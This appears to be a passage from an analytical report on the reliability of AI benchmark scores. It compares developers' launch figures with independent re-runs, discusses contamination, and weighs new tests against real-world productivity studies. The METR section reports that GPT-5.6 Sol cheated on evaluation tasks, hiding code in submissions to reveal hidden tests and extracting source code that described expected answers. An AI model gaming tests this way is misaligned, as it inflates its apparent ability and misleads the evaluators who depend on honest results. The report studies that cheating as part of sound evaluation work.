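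*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a standard form for reporting test settings, with fields for the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Completed forms would have helped explain why Opus 5 had three scores on OSWorld 2.0, and would have clearly shown that two harnesses were used for Astra's and Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Most of the form takes little work because the tester already knows the answers, but publishing an exact copy of the test environment takes more.

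Even academic researchers seldom disclose this much. Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they filled the five fields. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models. The averages are rough because one person did all the scoring in a single pass. They measure how much the papers disclose, not how accurate their results are.

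Change notes, which Chen suggested, are the easiest of these rules to follow and the most relevant to the Astra post. A dated line with the old value, the new value and the reason would have shown readers whether Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score had changed because of a new run, a different source or a typing error. Such a note would take minutes to write, although it would also draw attention to mistakes.

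OpenAI already logs corrections in its system cards. A September 22 entry in the Astra card's change log records that OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration. The card now lists 64.7% on HealthBench Professional, while the launch post had 63.4%. The entry gives the reason but not the old scores, so readers can't tell from the log alone how large the correction was. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, and Anthropic dated and explained its June correction to the Fable 5 system card. The Astra launch post, which far more people read, has no change log.

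None of these rules would reveal a test that a developer ran and then left out. For that, developers would have to announce their tests before they had the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. A weaker rule would have them rerun every test from the previous launch and report the results, at least in the system card, or explain why they dropped it. The extra runs would cost money, and some would be on tests that are already too easy. But readers could then tell whether a company dropped a test because it was saturated or because the score fell.

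## What independent re-runs of the same tests find

Outsiders can check many launch scores by running the same test on the released model and measuring the re-run gap.

### How an outsider re-runs a test

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, is one of the easiest tests to repeat. The evaluator sends the model each question with four possible answers, and a program reads the chosen letter from the reply. Evaluators still run it in different ways. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares four software packages that run the test. Each uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how random the model's answers are, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeating the test with identical settings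 produced a similar spread.

The scoring program can also lower a score. In Epoch AI's tests, the older model Yi-34B-Chat got 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often failed to give its answer in the required format.

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to use the developer's API, the service through which other software sends requests to the model. The evaluator can run an open model on its own machines or pay a hosting company to run it. Epoch found that the choice of host caused the largest errors in its tests of open models. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One host never received the effort setting correctly, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Hosts also had more trouble with new models, which people most want independent results for.

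For agents, the harness matters most. Epoch reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model.

Epoch AI mostly runs SWE-bench Verified with a simple common harness, with internet access blocked and later commits removed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a major upgrade to the harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch's older, lower scores therefore partly reflected its testing setup.

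Evaluators repeat tests to reduce noise. Epoch, for example, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. Repeats don't help if the model fails to answer. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newly released o3 and o4-mini at high effort in 2025, both often returned nothing, and *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that ARC Prize kept those runs off the leaderboard.

### Epoch AI's check of eight published scores

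Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight models with its own results. It chose the best model it had tested from each developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
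| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

The last column is the difference divided by the standard error. For GPT-5,

z = (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2 = 0.55.

If the published score differed from Epoch's only by chance, a gap at least this large would occur about 59% of the time. A difference is conventionally considered significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. None of the eight differences came close to that threshold, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

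Despite LeCun's remark about fudged Llama 4 results, the re-run gives little reason to doubt Meta's GPQA score for Maverick. Maverick has the largest positive difference in the table, but 2.8 points is only one standard error. The re-run doesn't show whether results on other tests were fudged.

However, the study could easily miss a moderate gap in any one model. The typical standard error is 2.7 points, so a published score has to be about 5 points too high before the difference becomes statistically significant.

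Averaging the models gives a more sensitive test. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven published scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's. If the seven errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 = 1.0 point.

A lead of about one standard error could easily be chance. The noise in this comparison is probably smaller than Epoch's standard error, though, because most of that error comes from the small number of questions, and the developers used the same 198. Six of the seven published scores were higher than Epoch's, which would happen about 6% of the time if each were equally likely to fall above or below. A small systematic lead is therefore plausible, but 1.1 points is only about two questions.

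Other re-runs have found larger gaps. Anthropic reported 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but can't say which, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Its later study didn't cover this case because it included only one model per developer.

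In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked how Google had obtained 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models. The user's re-run and Artificial Analysis's results were both 3 to 4 points lower. The 86.4% matches the published score for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Epoch's table, where the gap is only 1.6 points.

Agreement between a launch score and a re-run is no evidence against contamination, because the outsider asks the same exposed questions. A model that has memorised an answer will give it to anyone. Suppose c is the number of points a model gains from contamination and h the number it gains from the developer's favourable settings. With q as the model's true quality, and leaving out noise,

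launch score − re-run score = (q + c + h) − (q + c) = h.

Comparing a developer's GPQA score with Epoch's re-run cannot reveal contamination, or a fault in the questions or grader, if it affects both runs equally. Epoch warns that models may have seen benchmark questions in training. Its study is good evidence that the released models could achieve the GPQA scores developers reported, but it does not show how well those models would do on new science questions.

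### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 with a high score on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of original, research-level mathematics problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen said o3 solved over 25% of the problems "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while existing models solved less than 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it solved about 10% of the problems in Epoch's own test.

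Epoch offered three possible explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, used more computation, or tested o3 on different problems. The benchmark had 180 problems in its November 2024 version and 290 in the version Epoch used.

The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Scoring 25% on the first set means solving 45 problems, and scoring 10% on the second means solving 29. If the second set included all of the first, the released o3 solved at most 29 problems from the first set, or 16% of it.

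The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, according to ARC Prize, which had tested the earlier one. ARC Prize said the released model was tuned for chat and products and was available only in smaller compute tiers. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised it for speed and real-world use.

OpenAI's December results included a lower bound that matched what Epoch later found. But the advertised gain, from under 2% to over 25%, came from a system that customers couldn't buy in April. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did better than the released o3, scoring 15% to 19% in the same round of tests, as Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* (2025).

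Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch held back for independent testing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and did not get it until around the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

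The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. OpenAI could have used this access to inflate its score, but having access isn't evidence that it did. Training on the solutions also wouldn't readily explain the fall from 25% to 10%, because it would have helped the model in Epoch's test too.

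Comparing scores on the 50 held-back problems with scores on the rest would be a better check. But at a score of about 10%, a result on 50 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, so only a large advantage would be detectable.

Epoch AI has since revised FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed broadly similar. Both disputed o3 scores therefore came from a set with many faulty problems and could have been too low. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

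The problems are also becoming too easy for the best models. In September 2026, OpenAI published a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. That month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a successor made up of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a form that the proof-checking language Lean can verify. No developer could have bought the solutions in advance, though later models may learn from published solutions.

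### The claim about Kimi K2

A difference in test settings can easily be mistaken for an inflated score. According to MindStudio's *What Is the Humanities Last Exam Benchmark?*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that its model Kimi K2 scored about 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but independent testers got only 29.4%. MindStudio doesn't name the testers or say whether they gave the model tools. It sells access to more than 200 models and recommends its own platform for comparing them.

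The figures fit a later model, Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.5*, reports scores on the full exam of 50.2% with tools and 30.1% without. The supposedly independent 29.4% is 20.8 points below the first score but only 0.7 points below the second. Most likely, someone compared Moonshot's score with tools to an outside score without tools, and attached the wrong model name. Nobody can check whether the other settings matched without knowing who ran the outside test.

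The 29.4% fits the intermediate model, Kimi K2 Thinking, less well. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured that model at 22.3%, and *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* states that it did so without tools. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* had advertised state-of-the-art results on the exam for an agent that reasons while using tools.

Tools make a large difference on this exam because they let the model search the web, open pages and run code. Moonshot AI lists these tools in its launch notes for K2.5 and says it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to keep the model from finding leaked answers. The model could still have found copies elsewhere on the web. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from retrieved answers, but a re-run without tools can't show how much.

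### What current evaluators find, and who pays them

CAISI's recent reports on Chinese models show how a re-run can confirm a developer's individual score and still cast doubt on its broader claims. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which by DeepSeek's own figures was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result but judged the model closer to GPT-5, then eight months old.

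The two assessments differ mainly because they used different tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, almost level with Opus 4.6 at 91%. It fell well behind on two tests whose questions are not public. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

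CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't select them because DeepSeek did badly on them. It also reproduced the GPQA score, so a basic fault in its installation of the model is unlikely to explain the low scores. The harness could still suit some models better than others.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern in July. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. To treat the model fairly, CAISI ran the weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests in CAISI's suite. Scores on those tests were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

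CAISI also measured lower scores on SWE-bench Verified for two American models than Anthropic reported at launch. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in CAISI's test and 88.6% in Anthropic's, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.6% and 93.9%. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore 2.5 points in CAISI's results, compared with 5.3 in Anthropic's. CAISI's estimate of the lead has a standard error of about 2 points, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic's figures exaggerated it. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget.

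In late 2025, CAISI measured Kimi K2 Thinking at 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 at 63.0%. A different harness might have closed the gap.

CAISI doesn't depend on customers, but it is a US government body that compares Chinese models with American ones, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI also tested versions of the American models that had some safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public.

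Artificial Analysis has more commercial ties. It sells market research, advice and custom benchmarking to companies, and in November 2026 it launched a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, one of the developers it ranks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. For its main index, Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts, without worked examples. For a test of office work, it uses its own harness, which gives models a command line and a web browser, as its *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes.

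The evaluator published results for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, which suggests that it had early access to the model. Evaluators that rely on such access have a reason to keep developers happy, but this one still ranked a rival's model first in coding.

Vals AI, a venture-backed company, tests models on legal, financial and other professional tasks. According to Sacra's *Vals AI*, it has raised $45 million, including $40 million in an August 2026 round led by Andreessen Horowitz. It publishes its settings and a margin of error for each result. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, lists Moonshot as the provider, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,000 output tokens (the pieces of text models read and write). That limit could matter, because Epoch found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and Moonshot gave K2.5 up to 96,000.

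Epoch gets most of its funding from grants and donations, and some from commissioned work. It publishes the models' full answers for most of its own tests, so readers can check for cut-off replies and grading mistakes themselves. For FrontierMath, it does this only for the public problems, because publishing the others would spoil the test.

An independent evaluator can also confirm a launch score by using the developer's preferred test conditions. OpenAI told Forlini that ARC Prize's independent test had confirmed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but that score came from the run that used OpenAI's own memory features.

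### How METR counted runs with cheating

An outside evaluator also has to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, faced this problem in June 2026 while estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

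Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the four tasks gives three successes in six, or 50%. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in all three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
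| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of the resulting estimate is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

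Of the three methods, METR's standard one gives the most sensible cautious estimate of what Sol had demonstrated, but it may understate what the model could do. Sol might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's sealed tests. Counting every cheating attempt as a success is harder to defend, because it gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

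METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent judgement rested partly on the developer's own results.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version with fewer restrictions. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

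## Whether gains carry over to new tests and real work

Re-running a benchmark can't rule out that the model was trained for it. Better evidence of a gain comes from questions that neither the old nor the new model could have seen, or from work whose value doesn't depend on a known grader.

### Comparing gains on old and new tests

The simplest measure of how much of a gain carries over is

transfer ratio = gain on the new test / gain on the known test.

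The hypothetical Larch 2 gained 7 points on new tasks and 12 on the known benchmark, a ratio of 7/12, or 0.58. A difference in difficulty between the two tests can produce such a ratio by itself, so the ratio doesn't show that 42% of the advertised progress was false.

Suppose a new model improves by the same amount on three tests, measured in logits (the scale that stretches scores near 0% and 100%). An improvement of 1 logit looks like this:

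| Test | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| Medium | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| Nearly saturated | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

The ratio is 0.31 if the medium test is the known one and the very hard test is new, but about 8 if the nearly saturated test is the known one and the medium test is new. Comparing logits would give a ratio of 1 in both cases. But logits also mislead when broken tasks cap the score below 100%, and a single question can change them a lot near either end of the scale.

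A new test also gives little evidence of progress until someone runs an older model on it. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, a set of more than 700 science questions. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks. The research tasks were evidently much harder for the model, but the scores don't show whether it had improved on them more or less than on older tests.

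### Competitions, renewed tests and private questions

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every July, so models can't have memorised the answers. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of them, for 28 of 42 points. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems, for 35 points, in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The extra problem could be luck, but working without translation and finishing in hours is a clear improvement. But these were special systems, not the models in launch tables. For released models, the best evidence from competitions is the AIME 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which found no clear sign of inflated scores.

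Some coding tests regularly add new problems. One of them, LiveCodeBench, records each problem's publication date, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after the model's release. In 2024, the benchmark's creators found that one of DeepSeek's early coding models did much worse on problems published after its release than on older ones. Problems can also get harder from month to month, so this comparison needs a second model with a different release date as a control.

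Private test questions stay useful for longer than public ones. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% in July, a gain of 0.7 points. Anthropic's launch scores for the same two models on SWE-bench Pro rose 15.8 points, from 53.4% to 69.2%. The transfer ratio, which is the PortBench gain divided by the SWE-bench Pro gain, is therefore about 0.04.

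That ratio probably understates Opus 4.8's improvement. The PortBench scores come from two rounds of testing, possibly with different settings, and the benchmark covers only one kind of programming. When Cursor blocked access to leaked answers on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 still led Opus 4.6 by about 6 points. Both results suggest that Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.6 by less than the launch scores indicated.

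### DeepSWE

Datacurve released the DeepSWE benchmark in May 2026, with 113 tasks drawn from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. It never submitted its solutions to those projects, so no model could have trained on them at the time. According to Epoch AI, every model uses the same harness, attempts the full set four times and has no internet access.

VentureBeat gives these results from the launch:

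| Model | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 16 points. Even if the repeated attempts added no information, the standard error of that difference would be about 6.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5 also scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the new test, although it had scored 1.2 points lower in Cursor's ordinary run of SWE-bench Multilingual. A new test can therefore show progress that an old one does not. The transfer ratio is useless here because the change on the known test is close to zero and slightly negative.

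The models' scores spanned 30 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 points on DeepSWE. Haiku 4.5 fell furthest, from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to 0% on DeepSWE. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that some mid-tier models had inflated scores on easier and possibly contaminated tests.

Longer tasks would also widen the gaps between models' scores, even if no model had cheated. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, while its instructions are less than half as long. If two models complete each stage of a task correctly 98% and 90% of the time, they succeed on a 5-stage task 90% and 59% of the time, a difference of 31 points. With 25 stages, the figures are 60% and 7%, a difference of 53 points.

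Instructions may also have held some models back on SWE-Bench Pro, where the prompt instructs agents not to modify any tests. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in over 80% of their DeepSWE runs, but in only 28% and 18% of their SWE-Bench Pro runs. Testing their work probably helps them, so some of the difference between the benchmarks likely comes from the prompt.

DeepSWE's harness makes models edit files through the command line instead of the editing tools their developers trained them to use, which may lower some scores. The tasks leave out C++ and Java and include little refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Datacurve published the full dataset at launch, so later models may have been trained on it. The scores of 67% to 75% that four companies reported in September are therefore weaker evidence than the May results.

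### Whether open-weight models lose more on unseen tests

Many people suspect that open-weight models, which anyone can download, do well on famous benchmarks and badly elsewhere. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this suspicion. The model nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond but trailed it by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

GPQA is close to saturated, which compresses differences between models. V4 Pro's deficits on the two private tests are about 0.65 and 0.69 logits. The same deficit on GPQA would put V4 Pro at about 84%, 6 points below its actual score. Saturation therefore explains much of why its deficit looks smaller on GPQA, but perhaps not all of it. The 6-point difference is about two standard errors on a 198-question test, and the private tests also measure different skills.

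The DeepSWE results suggest that a model's size or price affects its performance on longer tasks more than whether it is open. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored only 24%, the same as GPT-5.4-mini and well above Haiku 4.5, which are two of the cheaper closed models.

Both closed and open models failed almost every problem in the strange programming languages of EsoLang-Bench. With no worked examples, the three closed models that Sharma and Chopra tested solved 6, 7 and 8 of 400 combinations of problem and language. The open Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 2 and 3. These scores are too close to zero to show which group lost more. The strongest models' small gaps on GSM1k also suggest that general ability matters.

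Developers of open models may well optimise more for public benchmarks, since good scores are their main advertising. To isolate that effect, a tester would have to take open and closed models of similar size and age that score the same on a known test, then give both a new test of similar difficulty. CAISI came closest to this, but it compared V4 Pro with models that may have used far more computation.

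### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Automated grading can't measure everything that matters in real work, even on a new test. METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's grading with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks, without knowing who or what had written them. All of the changes counted in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests.

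Reviewers disagree even about good code, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had already adopted them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points lower than the test score (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't fix the bug.

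Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is strong evidence that the scores overstated how much usable code the models wrote, but weak evidence that they overstated how fast the models improved.

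Some improvements also didn't show up in test scores. The main change from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was better code quality, which the benchmark's grader can't detect.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found only one where a valid change had failed. Aggarwal and Hu later found that loosened tests accepted 61% of failed solutions, so tests may reject valid changes more often than METR's check found, though a solution that passes looser tests may still be too messy for a maintainer. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after feedback. The newest models in METR's study, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, date from August and September 2025, so its 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026.

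### Controlled studies of productivity

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI use on each of 246 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20% slowdown with AI. The best models at the time could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee faster work.

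METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but no longer trusts its data. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who expect the most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured benefit is too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure how much time developers spent when they ran several agents at once.

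METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months apart. Each participant had eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

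speed-up = 8/4.4 = 1.8.

This directly measures what a newer model added to human work, which launch scores can't do. But it covers only one task, and that task has a clear numerical goal, like the ones models train on.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily mean a company finishes more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and code submissions by 23%. The number of finished tasks and projects did not increase significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%.

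Chen and Stratton trace the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. This fits the finding by METR's maintainers that many AI-written changes work but aren't ready to use. The companies didn't adopt agents at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The data also end before the release of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Slow review would limit output even if the models wrote perfect code, so a limit on output isn't evidence against progress in the models.

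### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons

Combining many tests makes a measure less dependent on any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores from dozens of benchmarks and models each score as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ reverses the logit and turns the result into a share between 0 and 1. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, and a nearly saturated test doesn't make a large improvement look small.

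An index like this reduces the effect of problems that affect only one test. If contamination adds 10 points to one of 20 benchmarks, the average rises by half a point. A developer also gains less by publishing only its best results. But if practice on test-like problems adds 4 points to all 20, the average rises by the full 4 points. Any launch scores included in the index still reflect the favourable settings used to produce them.

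METR runs its own tests to measure models' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed half the time. This limits developers' ability to publish results selectively or choose favourable settings. METR also counts cheating as failure, which limits how much models can raise their scores by retrieving answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

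The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

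Changing the tasks affects models unequally. When METR (2026) introduced a new task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version, although none of the models had changed.

Single estimates of long horizons are also noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, though METR measured it on different tasks.

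Training on similar tasks can inflate time horizons too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most at the time, and that most of them were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning work, which developers deliberately train for. Solving one or two more of these tasks would noticeably lengthen a model's measured horizon. METR has since added tasks, which reduces the problem, but developers still have good commercial reasons to train on this kind of work.

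Both measures also favour work with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other work. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in open models up to early 2025. For a given amount of training computation, the best attainable scores stayed about the same on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics.

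METR added some tasks that require judgement to its November tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gains carry over to some extent.

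METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an estimate of progress can depend on the choice of benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

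Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons for real work than those extrapolated from benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with an extrapolation that converts ECI scores into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

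Part of this difference comes from the extrapolation. METR's measurements reached 27 hours only at 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter. When Naam compares the same models, the factor falls from 133 to 33.

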